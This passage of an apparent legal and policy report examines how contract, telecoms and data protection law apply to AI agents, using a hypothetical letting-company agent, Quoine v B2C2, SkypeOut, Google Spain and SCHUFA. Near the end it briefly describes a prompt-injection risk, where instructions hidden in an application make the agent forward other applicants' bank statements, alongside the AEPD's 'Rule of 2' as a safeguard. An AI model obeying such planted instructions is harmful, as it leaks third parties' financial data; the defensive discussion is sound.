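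The shortage made it look as though two other customers, who had borrowed the currency ether, could no longer cover their loans. The exchange's software automatically bought ether for them at the best price still available, which was B2C2's. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that B2C2's software would have a price to use even if the exchange had no orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

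Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was unilateral mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew of the mistake. In Singapore a court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. The defence was hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

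The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, had in mind. They could infer this from what B2C2's software did because it was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and chose the price mainly to protect B2C2's system. The majority accepted this and upheld the contracts. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

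The trial judge had reached the same result in 2019 by asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019) published a critique that reimagines an earlier Singapore case with software as the buyer. In the original case, a seller advertised a laser printer online for S$66 instead of S$3,854, and buyers ordered hundreds. Because those buyers were human, the court could find that they knew about the error. If software had placed the orders, a human seller could not practically prove that the software's programmer had known.

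The Court of Appeal partly met this objection by extending the relevant period up to the moment of contract. A trader who discovers the error and leaves the program running can no longer rely on earlier ignorance. Wilful blindness also counts as knowledge. But a trader who sleeps through the error still does not know of it, which gives traders who use software an advantage over those who do not.

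Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have set the trades aside, since no third party had lost anything by relying on them. The majority thought it artificial to ask what a trader would have thought, because the parties had chosen a method of trading that gave them no chance to check the terms before each trade was made. Their objection is strongest for professional traders on an exchange whose rules stated that completed orders were irreversible, and weaker for a small business that has never thought about the risk.

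### When no programmer chose the step

The majority's method depends on a programmer who chose the price, but no one did that for the letting company's agent. The AI developer trained a general model and has never heard of the company. The deployer wrote instructions for managing property but did not decide how many credit reports to buy. The manager only set a goal and granted permissions.

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes him as saying that the programs before him had "no mind of their own". For a kitchen blender he would look to whoever put the ingredients in, and for trading software to the programmer. Like the person using the blender, an agent's user chooses the task and starts the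 machine, but the agent's user cannot foresee the result.

In *Quoine*, the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, was useful because he had thought about the price and could explain it. Determinism is not quite the right dividing line either, because a developer could make a language model give the same answer every time to the same prompt without anyone having considered that answer in advance.

UNCITRAL discussed a rule on state of mind that would have been based on how a person had designed the system and the circumstances in which they deployed it. The delegates dropped the rule and left the matter to judges because legal requirements vary so much. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes the UK Supreme Court as confident that judges will find the governing mind of robots as they do for companies, but notes that the question had not yet arisen in a British court.

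### Forty reports or four thousand

Suppose the letting agent needs 40 credit reports at £10 each but orders 4,000. The supplier bills monthly, so the card's spending limit does not stop the order, and the letting company owes £40,000 instead of £400.

Under both Section 14 and Article 12, the contract is probably valid even though nobody reviewed it. Article 7 of the new Model Law attributes the order to the letting company rather than the software firm, because the company used the system to buy reports. The company may have a separate claim against the software firm in contract or negligence. Article 14 of the 2005 convention lets a natural person withdraw some typing errors made when dealing with someone else's system, but here the buyer's own software made the mistake.

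The company's best hope is Article 8. It could probably show that it did not reasonably expect to buy a hundred reports for every flat, unless the software firm had warned it about runaway orders. The harder condition concerns what the supplier should have known. If the supplier's records show that the customer has 40 flats and usually buys 40 reports a month, an order for 4,000 is clearly unusual. But if the supplier sells in bulk to national landlords and knows nothing about this company, the order may not seem unusual.

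How the agent places the order also matters. One order for 4,000 reports might alert the supplier, but an agent stuck in a loop could place 4,000 orders for one report each. Each order would look normal by itself, and the supplier might have no reason for suspicion until several hundred had gone through. Under Article 8, a court would consider each action "in the light of all the circumstances", so it could excuse the later orders and enforce the earlier ones.

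In Singapore the majority's test would probably require the company to pay. Whoever programmed the supplier's website would have expected some customers to order thousands of reports, and so would not have thought that such an order could only be a mistake. Mance's test would be more favourable to the company, because a reasonable supplier who knew about the 40 flats would see an error at once. A court could then cancel the order if the supplier had not yet done the work. If the supplier had already bought the underlying data from others, cancelling would just move the loss to a business that had done nothing wrong.

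Attribution works well without any reference to AI. The mental element is harder, as is a remedy that depends on what the other side should have noticed. Requiring a spending cap on every account the agent could use would prevent most of the loss, but that would be a rule about capabilities, which contract law does not impose.

### Tool or agent

UNCITRAL treats automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". This approach is useful because it makes clear that the supplier should bill the user. The user chose to delegate the purchase and could have set a limit, while the supplier had no say in either decision.

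One objection is that a tool does not normally choose the supplier, quantity and price. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a newsletter essay by a non-lawyer, replies that people already answer for tools they do not understand, such as a car's lane-keeping system. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can watch the road and take over, while the manager sees only the log or the bill afterwards. Reed and colleagues object that people are not absolutely liable for their machines or their human agents, and that liability depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. This is a serious point about fault and regulation, but it has less force in contract, where someone must bear the cost of a bad order even if nobody was careless.

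The essay proposes combining the tool view with agency law, the rules about people who act for others. The user would be responsible for what the AI does unless the AI "wildly violates" the scope of its employment. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompts would define that scope. Arbitrators or civil courts would settle disputes and refine the rules case by case. This approach is attractive because judges have spent centuries deciding cases in which someone exceeded instructions and would not need to design a new system.

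Agency law leads to much the same result as Article 8 for the credit reports. The manager never gave the software actual authority to buy 4,000 reports, but a principal is also bound by apparent authority, which arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The company gave the supplier grounds for that belief by letting the software order through its account. The supplier could enforce the order unless it knew or should have known that the software was exceeding its authority.

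The two approaches diverge when the software has exceeded any authority, real or apparent. A human agent who does this can be personally liable to the outsider, but software has no money and cannot be sued. The essay suggests that the developer might be liable instead. That liability would be hard to justify to a developer that never dealt with the supplier, and developers would have a strong reason to write user agreements that put almost anything within the software's authority. The supplier also cannot read the prompts that are supposed to define that authority.

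Agency law generally treats what an agent learns in the course of its work as known to the principal, so a company cannot stay ignorant by leaving everything to its staff. Extending this rule to software would remove the advantage that *Quoine* gives to unattended programs. However, software may not know anything in the sense the law intends, and an AI agent's account of its own reasoning is unreliable evidence.

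A court could avoid that argument by adapting Mance's test and asking what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information the software received. The software's inputs and orders are usually on record. If a buyer's agent ordered hundreds of printers at S$66, the seller would only need to show that the agent had also retrieved the usual price of S$3,854.

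## How telecoms law applied the same rules to every network

Until 2002, a European telecoms company's duties depended largely on the kind of network it ran. Maxwell and Bourreau write in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* that telephone, cable and mobile networks each had separate rules. Separate rules made sense while telephone lines carried calls and cables carried television. With what the industry called convergence, cable companies could sell telephone calls and telephone companies could sell video, so two firms might offer a household the same service under different laws. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2016) traces the reform that followed to a 1997 European Commission consultation paper on convergence.

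### One test for every network

The reform's main statute was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/21/EC* (2002), known as the Framework Directive. It defined an electronic communications network as a system for conveying signals "by wire, by radio, by optical or by other electromagnetic means", whatever information the signals contained. Satellites, mobile masts, television cables and power lines could all qualify. Other laws still governed the content of programmes and websites.

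The directive required national regulators to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of technology-neutral rules, but governments could still promote a particular service, such as digital television, if they had a good reason.

Regulators now had to ask whether any company had too much power in a market, rather than what kind of network it owned. They did this in four steps:

1. The Commission recommended a list of markets that might need regulation.
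2. Each national regulator defined the markets in its own country and analysed the competition in them.
3. If a market was effectively competitive, the regulator had to withdraw any special duties there.
4. If it was not, the regulator identified the companies with "significant market power" and imposed duties on them, such as giving competitors access to their lines.

A company had significant market power if it could act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors and customers. This is the ordinary test of dominance in competition law. Competition law defines a market by the products that customers treat as substitutes, so if households would readily switch from a telephone line to a cable connection, both belong in the same market and the regulator must assess them together.

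Maxwell and Bourreau point out that regulators applied the same test to every network but reached different results. Regulators generally found that customers did not treat mobile and fixed lines as substitutes, so mobile operators escaped most retail regulation while the former telephone monopolies did not. Some regulators required the owners of copper networks to share their lines but did not require this of other networks' owners. These differences are compatible with neutrality because they depended on evidence about competition, which could change.

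The approach also made the law less predictable. Some of the former monopolies complained that they could not tell whether they would have to share new fibre networks with competitors, and that this discouraged them from building any. To limit this problem, the directive warned regulators against imposing inappropriate duties in newly emerging markets, where the first successful company will naturally have a large share.

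### The GSM Directive

In 1987, by contrast, the European GSM Directive required member states to reserve part of the 900 MHz radio band for a single digital mobile system, which became the GSM standard. Policymakers wanted travellers to be able to use one phone across Europe, and manufacturers to have a large market for handsets. A technology-neutral rule could not have guaranteed either, because it would have let each country or operator choose a different system. GSM spread around the world, though nobody can know how well the industry would have done by agreeing on a standard itself.

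The reservation became a problem when third-generation phones arrived. Signals in the 900 MHz band travel further than those at the higher frequencies first used for 3G, so using the band for 3G would have let operators cover the countryside with fewer masts. They had to wait until 2009, when the EU amended the directive to allow other systems in the band.

A broader reform in the same year made technology-neutral spectrum licences the general rule. An operator with an old GSM licence could now, in principle, use the same frequencies for 4G, but Maxwell and Bourreau explain that it first needed permission from the regulator, which considered the effect on competition and could redistribute frequencies between operators. Even a licence that names no technology can favour one, because engineers have a technology in mind when they choose the width of the channels and the gaps between them. Birnhack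 found the same kind of hidden assumption in data protection law.

### SkypeOut and Gmail

The Framework Directive also defined a communications service in neutral terms, as a service, normally paid for, that "consists wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". When the directive was written, the company that sold a telephone call usually helped to carry it. Internet companies then began to offer calls and messages over other companies' networks, and in June 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on two such services.

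SkypeOut was a paid feature of Skype that let people call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer or smartphone. The call travelled over the user's internet connection to a gateway, where telephone companies under contract to Skype took over. The Belgian regulator fined Skype €223,454 for offering a communications service without notifying the regulator, and Skype replied that it transmitted no signals itself.

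In *Skype v IBPT* (2019), the CJEU sided with the regulator. The test was who was responsible to users for the transmission, regardless of who owned the network. Skype was responsible because it took users' money and made the agreements that allowed their calls to connect, while the telephone companies had no contract with those users. Skype's terms said that it accepted no responsibility for transmission, but the court held that a company could not avoid regulation by writing such a clause. Some of the program's other features, such as instant messaging and file sharing, were not communications services under the definition.

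Google won the second case. The court accepted that Google took part in conveying Gmail messages, but *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that this was not enough. Internet access providers and other network operators carried the messages, and the court saw no basis for treating their work as Google's. Bird & Bird infers that telecoms law covered a company that in effect resold transmission as its own, but not one that only started a transmission that others carried out.

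The distinction is defensible, since Skype had paid for the last part of each call and Google had bought no equivalent service for each email. But it had little to do with what users experienced or what protection they needed. It also had the odd result that Gmail fell outside the definition although Google had its own network infrastructure, while SkypeOut fell within it although other companies carried its calls. The court thought Google's infrastructure might be subject to regulation separately.

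According to the directive's preamble, the law even covered "electronic mail conveyance services". That phrase is easiest to understand as describing an internet provider that supplies both the connection and the mailbox. Webmail separated the two, which made it unclear whether the phrase covered a company that supplied only the mailbox.

In July 2012, the German regulator told Google to register Gmail, and the German courts did not finish with the case until February 2020 (Clifford Chance, 2020). The Framework Directive ceased to apply that December.

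### New categories and new boundaries

Its replacement, the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, kept the conveyance of signals as one category of service and added two more, internet access and "interpersonal communications services", which let people exchange information directly with a limited number of recipients of their choice. The Code defines interpersonal communications services by what they enable users to do, so it no longer matters who carries the signals. McKenna, a competition lawyer at the firm Matheson, expected the new category to cover both Gmail and Skype.

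Within this category, the code also places more duties on a service that connects to ordinary telephone numbers than on a messaging app that does not use numbers. A company can therefore fall within the law without taking on every duty of a telephone operator, so the classification matters less than it did for Skype and Google.

Some cases are still difficult. The definition excludes services in which communication is only a minor feature, and the preamble gives the chat function in an online game as a possible example. Whether the chat is minor could depend on how people play the game.

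AI agents raise a different question because the preamble also excludes the exchange of information between machines. Messages involving companies count if a natural person acts for the company or takes part on at least one side. When the letting company's agent emails an applicant, the applicant is a person, but if the applicant also uses an agent, there may be no person on either side. An ordinary email service would still be covered because people also use it, but a messaging service built only for agents might not be an interpersonal service.

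The 2018 code remains in force, but on 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would combine it with several other telecoms laws in one regulation. At a meeting of ministers in June, member states supported the aims but objected to giving more power to the EU institutions, and several asked for more time (Szczepanski 2026, *Digital Networks Act*). By late October the European Parliament's lead negotiator had published a draft report, and committee amendments were still to come.

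Parts of the proposal are less neutral than the law of 2002. *Digital networks act legislation* (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026) says it includes provisions on moving from copper to fibre networks. The draft report would add a category for companies that account for at least 2% of internet traffic to EU users at peak hours, and subject them to compulsory dispute resolution with telecoms operators. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, published by a technology industry campaign, Loi (2026) calls the 2% threshold arbitrary and asks how anyone would measure it across a decentralised internet. The threshold is not tied to any technology, but a company's duties would depend on measuring its share of traffic.

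### The American dispute

The United States kept separate rules for telephone, mobile and cable companies, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 also distinguished services by function. "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" uses telecommunications to let people do things with information, such as store, process or retrieve it. A company that sells telecommunications to the public is a common carrier, which must offer reasonable terms and may not discriminate unreasonably. Providers of information services have no such general duties.

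Broadband fits both descriptions. The provider carries data unchanged between a customer and a website, but it also looks up the website's address and may store copies of popular pages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 2002 that cable broadband was an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Brand X* in 2005. The majority found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's homes but denies that it offers delivery.

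The FCC reclassified broadband as telecommunications in 2015 so that it could impose strong net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It reversed itself in 2017 and again in 2024, each time after control of the agency had passed to the other party, even though Congress had not changed the definitions.

On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FCC's latest decision. Because the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* the previous year, the judges interpreted the statute themselves. They held that broadband is an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve information, even if someone else stores it. The classification should now be more stable, but the FCC can no longer impose common-carrier rules on broadband unless Congress or the Supreme Court restores that power.

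This dispute has lasted so long partly because the wording was vague, but also because so much depended on one label that each side had good reason to keep fighting over it. The EU avoided this particular fight by adopting a regulation in 2015 that imposed net neutrality duties directly on internet access providers. The Commission says its proposal (European Commission, 2026) would keep those duties.

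### Telecoms and AI as objects of regulation

Neutrality worked best in telecoms where companies sold substitutes in the same market. Regulators could compare a cable connection with a telephone line because customers were already doing so. The 2002 framework lasted through the arrival of fast broadband and smartphones. Definitions based on function also outlasted particular devices, but disputes shifted to where one function ended and another began. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which depends on whether the system infers how to generate outputs, could lead to similar disputes.

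The argument about substitutes applies to some uses of AI. If a landlord can screen tenants with a clerk, a fixed scoring formula or an AI agent, an applicant needs protection from unfair rejection in all three cases. A rule limited to one method would give landlords a reason to choose another. The case for neutrality is stronger when technology changes fast, because a regulator that prescribes a design is then more likely to choose a bad one. Maxwell and Bourreau draw this conclusion about technical standards in general.

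The SkypeOut test could also help to decide whom a rule binds. The software firm that supplies the letting agent runs it on another company's model, much as Skype relied on other companies' networks. Under a similar test, the firm would be responsible to the letting company for the whole service, even if it disclaimed responsibility for the model. The analogy is weaker on control, because a telephone company can promise with some confidence to connect calls, but an AI developer cannot promise how its model will behave in every situation.

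Other features of telecoms law are harder to transfer. Its economic rules applied to companies with market power, which worked well because the harms that lawmakers feared, such as high prices or the exclusion of competitors, came from that power. An AI agent can reject tenants unlawfully or break into a computer even if its developer has a tiny share of the market, and no single measure covers all the harms that AI might cause.

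A telephone network also has a narrow purpose, to deliver a signal intact. But the letting agent writes advertisements, scores applicants, makes payments and signs contracts, and the same model might write software for someone else. A law that classified AI by function would have to put one system in many categories, or wait to see what its user asked it to do.

Radio rules also have the advantage that engineers can measure interference. Maxwell and Bourreau accept that a rule specifying only the result may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is high, as with nuclear power stations. Some AI agents may meet both conditions, since a developer cannot test every situation in which an agent will act. Lawmakers may therefore have to require particular safeguards before the release of an agent with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computers. The case for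 requiring them is much weaker for an agent that only advertises flats.

Some problems with agents resemble the one that GSM solved. For example, websites and agents could benefit from a common way for agents to identify themselves and show whom they act for. If the law only gave agents a technology-neutral duty to identify themselves, some websites might not be able to read the identification. A law could require a shared standard, but the experience with GSM suggests letting a regulator replace that standard without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

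## Data protection law and automated decisions

The central question in the European telecoms cases was which company was responsible for a call or message that several companies carried. Data protection law addresses the same problem by making the controller responsible. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It needs a legal basis for using the data, must keep to a stated purpose and must answer requests from the people the data describes. It may hire another company, known as a processor, to handle the data on its instructions, but it remains responsible.

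The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, when most personal data was stored in databases whose owners knew roughly what was in them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept nearly the same definition of a controller. Neither law has a rule for search engines, scraping or chatbots, so judges and regulators had to work out who the controller was in each case.

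### From databases to chatbots

*Google Spain* (2014) concerned notices that a Spanish newspaper printed in 1998 about the forced sale of a man's property to recover his social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The CJEU held that Google was the controller of its search engine's collection and listing of information because Google decided why and how the search engine did this, even though the newspaper controlled the page. Google had argued that its software indexed every page alike, without distinguishing personal data, and an adviser to the court had largely agreed that the company was not a controller.

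The judges thus applied a definition written for databases to a search engine without amendment. The old rule fitted the new technology partly because the judges relaxed it. Google could not carry out all of a controller's duties for the whole web in advance, so the court required it to act only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, Google considers requests to remove particular results.

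Clearview AI, an American company, used software to gather photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces access to a searchable database of them. The Dutch data protection authority said the database held more than 30 billion photographs and fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024. Nobody at Clearview had selected the people in the database, but the company had decided to build it and had chosen its purpose. Clearview mainly argued that it had no office or customers in the EU. Regulators replied that the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU.

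Regulators had trouble making Clearview comply with data protection law. In 2022 the French authority, the CNIL, fined it €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held. In May 2023 the CNIL added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The law applied to the right company, but its remedies were weak because Clearview had no assets in Europe to seize.

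On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for training ChatGPT on that data, and that ChatGPT made false statements about people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. It also let people ask it to erase false information about them, but told the Garante that correcting the information was not yet technically possible. The GDPR gives people a right to correction, but the Garante let the service resume with erasure instead and continued its investigation.

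In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a system that automatically marked some benefit applications as risky, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported that the officials who checked these files received no explanation of the risk score. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules and suspicious officials also caused much of the harm. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. It found, among other things, that the tax authority still held data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018, although it should have deleted the data in January 2014.

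None of these organisations escaped responsibility by pointing out that software had picked the pages, faces or files. Regulators and judges asked who had chosen to run the software and for what purpose, and a company that uses an AI agent has also chosen to run software for a purpose.

### The cookie rule

The concept of the controller did not cover every new practice. In the early years of the web, a company could argue that the random number in a cookie did not identify anyone and so was not personal data. Lawmakers therefore protected the device itself. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a company had to inform people and let them refuse before it stored or read information on their devices. A 2009 amendment required companies to get consent first. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU confirmed that this rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, and that a pre-ticked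 box is not consent.

Hildebrandt and Tielemans use this rule as an example of compensation. Its binding text covers storing information on a device or accessing information stored there, without mentioning cookies, so it also applies to apps that read a phone's advertising identifier. The wording has lasted well, but asking for consent on every website has worked less well because people click banners without reading them.

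Agents could make this consent even less meaningful. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent might give consent on its user's behalf to get access to a news site, either by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated it. The AEPD advises companies not to let agents give consent without some control. It also notes that an agent can reduce tracking, because the websites it visits may learn nothing about the employee who needed the information.

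The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend several digital laws at once, would move part of the cookie rule into the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wanted the rule to stay in the ePrivacy Directive, the separate law on electronic communications. In June, a draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deleted the new GDPR article and amended the ePrivacy Directive instead. The governments also discussed a compulsory automated signal that would send a user's cookie preferences to every website. An agent could transmit this signal without making any choice of its own, which would be safer than letting it respond to cookie banners.

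### Responsibility for the letting agent's data

The AEPD treats an agent as one of the means a company uses to process data, so the company that chose it remains the controller. This company must work out the role of every other business involved, in much the same way as if a person had done the work. For the letting company, the result would probably be as follows:

- The letting company is the controller, because it decided to use applicants' data to choose tenants.
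- The software firm that supplies the agent is a processor, as is the AI developer whose model reads the emails, as long as both act only on the letting company's behalf.
- The credit agency is a separate controller, because it decides for itself what to hold about people and why.
- A website that only tells the agent about local rents, and receives no personal data, has no role.

These roles can change. If the AI developer used the applicants' emails to train its next model, it would become a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purpose. The AEPD expects the letting company to watch for this and to keep a record of where data go and who receives them. An agent that finds its own sources can make that record out of date within minutes. Among other measures, the AEPD suggests a list of approved services, which would keep the record accurate by limiting which services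 the agent can use.

In a July 2026 note on the CNIL's website, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) maintains that a controller must always be identifiable. But it warns that people may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where that information went or whom to ask to correct it. The letting company is responsible for the data wherever the agent put it, so it can help applicants by giving them a single contact.

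The mental element causes less difficulty in data protection law than it did in *Quoine*. In the leading case, the Berlin regulator fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen more than €14 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' records, including proof of income, that it no longer needed. The CJEU held in 2023 that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. But the regulator need not identify the individual at fault or show that management knew of the breach, provided the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. A company that gives an agent all its files and never checks what the agent keeps will find it hard to plead ignorance.

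The letting company might be fined even if its agent did something it never wanted, such as searching applicants' social media. In another judgment of the same day, about a Lithuanian Covid app, the CJEU held that a controller can be fined for what its processor did, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably have consented. The letting company set almost no arrangements and gave its agent open access to the web, so it could hardly argue that a search departed from those arrangements. It would have a better case if it had forbidden such searches and the software firm had ignored the ban.

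Data protection law has more gaps when a private individual uses an agent. The GDPR does not apply to someone who processes data for purely personal or household reasons, so an applicant whose own agent emails fifty landlords is not usually a controller. The company that supplies the agent can still have duties. Britain's ICO (2026) expects personal agents to pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances, and says people need assurance that their information is safe before they trust these agents.

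### Data that the agent chooses and remembers

A controller must collect personal data for specific purposes and must not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must limit the data to what those purposes require (data minimisation) and delete them when it no longer needs them. These duties depend on somebody having settled the purpose in advance.

Filling 40 flats is a business goal too broad to serve as a purpose under data protection law, because almost any information about a person might help to achieve it. The company needs a narrower purpose, such as checking that an applicant can pay the rent. CIANum says this is difficult with agents because they perform many tasks in different fields, so nobody can easily say where one use of data ends. If the letting agent read an applicant's posts online and inferred that she was pregnant, it would produce health data that nobody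 needed for checking her income. The GDPR clearly forbids this, but the agent will avoid it only if someone has turned the purpose into instructions and limits on access.

The AEPD argues that an agent does not necessarily use more data than a person. If an agent replaces a clerk and consults the same services, the processing is the same. In the AEPD's example, an organisation wants to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list and read everyone's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. A human or an agent could use either method, depending on the design and instructions.

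CIANum is more worried, because an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and documents can consult all of them to answer a single question, which a clerk with the same access would not have time to do. Organisations have long given staff wider access than their jobs require, and agents make this habit more harmful.

An agent's memory is harder to fit into the existing rules. CIANum distinguishes memory, which lasts from one task to the next, from context, which holds the instructions and messages for a task and disappears when the task ends. In its example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but cannot easily tell whether the agent's memory still contains the information, and the agent may go on using it.

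The AEPD further divides lasting memory into facts about people, records of past events and rules for doing a task. The letting agent could usefully store the fact that applicants often forget to attach their latest payslip, but it has no good reason to store which applicants were in debt. According to the AEPD, a company can keep everything in one store and let the agent select what to use, or it can give each purpose, case and user a separate compartment. If each applicant had a compartment, the letting company could delete the whole compartment once it no longer needed that applicant's file.

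In December 2023, the CJEU held that the German credit agency SCHUFA could not keep information about a person's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register did. The register kept it for six months, while SCHUFA kept it for three years. An AI letting agent that stored such an entry from a credit report could create the same problem even if nobody at the company had decided to keep it.

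Deleting everything quickly would also be risky, because both regulators and applicants who challenge a rejection need a record of what the agent did. The AEPD acknowledges that logs can protect people by allowing audits but can also become a form of surveillance, particularly when one model handles several kinds of work and its logs combine all the data. The letting company could store logs for disputes separately, where the agent cannot read them.

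The AEPD suggests a "Rule of 2", borrowed from computer security, which is in effect a capability-specific rule. It would allow an agent to do no more than two of three things: process material from unchecked sources, access sensitive information, and act without human supervision. The letting agent does all three, because it reads emails from strangers, holds their financial details, and sends messages and signs contracts by itself. Someone could hide instructions in an application that make the agent forward other applicants' bank statements. The company could comply by requiring approval before the agent sends any message that contains personal data. The AEPD presents the rule only as a minimum for security, but it is much clearer for a small company than the GDPR's general duty to take "appropriate" measures.

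Regulators can apply these duties without an agreed definition of agents. The CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an OECD report lists around ten definitions. The letting company is a controller whichever definition is used.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers any kind of software and applies because no human took part in the decision. In this report's terms, it is a capability-specific rule in a largely neutral law. Such rules predate today's AI. A 1978 French statute restricted decisions based only on an automated profile, and the 1995 directive contained a similar rule. In *SCHUFA* (2023), decided on the same day as the insolvency case, the CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, so people are protected without having to object first.

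The case also settled what counts as a decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score that predicted how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the customer, and the bank could not have explained it.

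The next requirement is that the decision rests "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision meets this requirement unless it meaningfully involves someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the decision.

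The decision must also have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The AEPD looks for the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a long or permanent impact, or in extreme cases to exclude or discriminate against people. According to the AEPD, Article 22 would not cover an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests. Refusing someone a flat would almost certainly be covered, at least where other flats are hard to find, but offering a viewing on Tuesday instead of Monday would not be, unless the flat had been let by then.

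A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The letting company could not easily rely on the contract exception, because regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly and a business with 40 flats could have an employee read the applications. Consent is also doubtful, because it must be freely given and someone who needs a home may feel unable to refuse. The company could make consent more genuine by offering an equally quick review by a person.

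If the company relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision, it must at least let the applicant give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human review it. Regulators can fine a company that breaches these rules up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and they set the amount case by case.

### Thirty steps to a rejection

Suppose the letting agent takes 30 steps between receiving an application and rejecting it. None of them is labelled as the decision.

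| Steps | What the agent does | Could this be the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Reads the application and asks for missing payslips | Yes, if it drops an applicant who has not replied within an hour |
| 7–14 | Buys a credit report, checks the employer and searches the web | Not by itself, but the credit agency's score could be a decision by the agency |
| 15–21 | Estimates income and scores the applicant | Yes, if the later steps nearly always follow the score |
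| 22–26 | Ranks the applicants and offers viewings to the top five | Yes, for anyone who loses all chance of a flat |
| 27–30 | Writes the rejection, sends it and closes the file | It carries out the decision, and may also be the moment when the agent takes it |

The last step is the easiest to find but often the least important. If the score at step 21 was below a fixed limit, it had already settled the outcome, and the email at step 29 only reported it. In other cases, an applicant whom the agent placed at the bottom of the list at step 23 might never hear back. The CJEU's broad concept of a decision should cover that ranking too, because it had the same effect as a refusal.

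Usually, nobody has to identify which step was the decision, because the letting company controls the whole chain. The applicant can treat the outcome as the company's decision and ask how the agent reached it. Splitting the chain into small steps does not help the company avoid Article 22, which depends on the effect on the person. The exact step matters when another company was responsible for it, like the credit agency here, or when a human was involved partway through.

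A human may also take part in the decisions about some applicants but not others. An applicant whom the agent excluded at step 23 never reached the manager, so the decision about that applicant was wholly automated. This is true even if the manager met and carefully considered everyone on the shortlist, and the company can truthfully say that a person chose every tenant.

### A click at the end

Suppose an employee must confirm each rejection, but the agent presents 200 at once and the employee presses "approve all". CIANum, citing *SCHUFA*, concludes that human intervention must be real and must influence the final decision, so formal approval is not enough. This conclusion is right, but the regulators' guidelines support it more directly than *SCHUFA* does, because the court was considering how far a bank relied on another company's score.

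In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same principle to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts. Uber's systems had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was hardly more than symbolic and that the decisions were automated.

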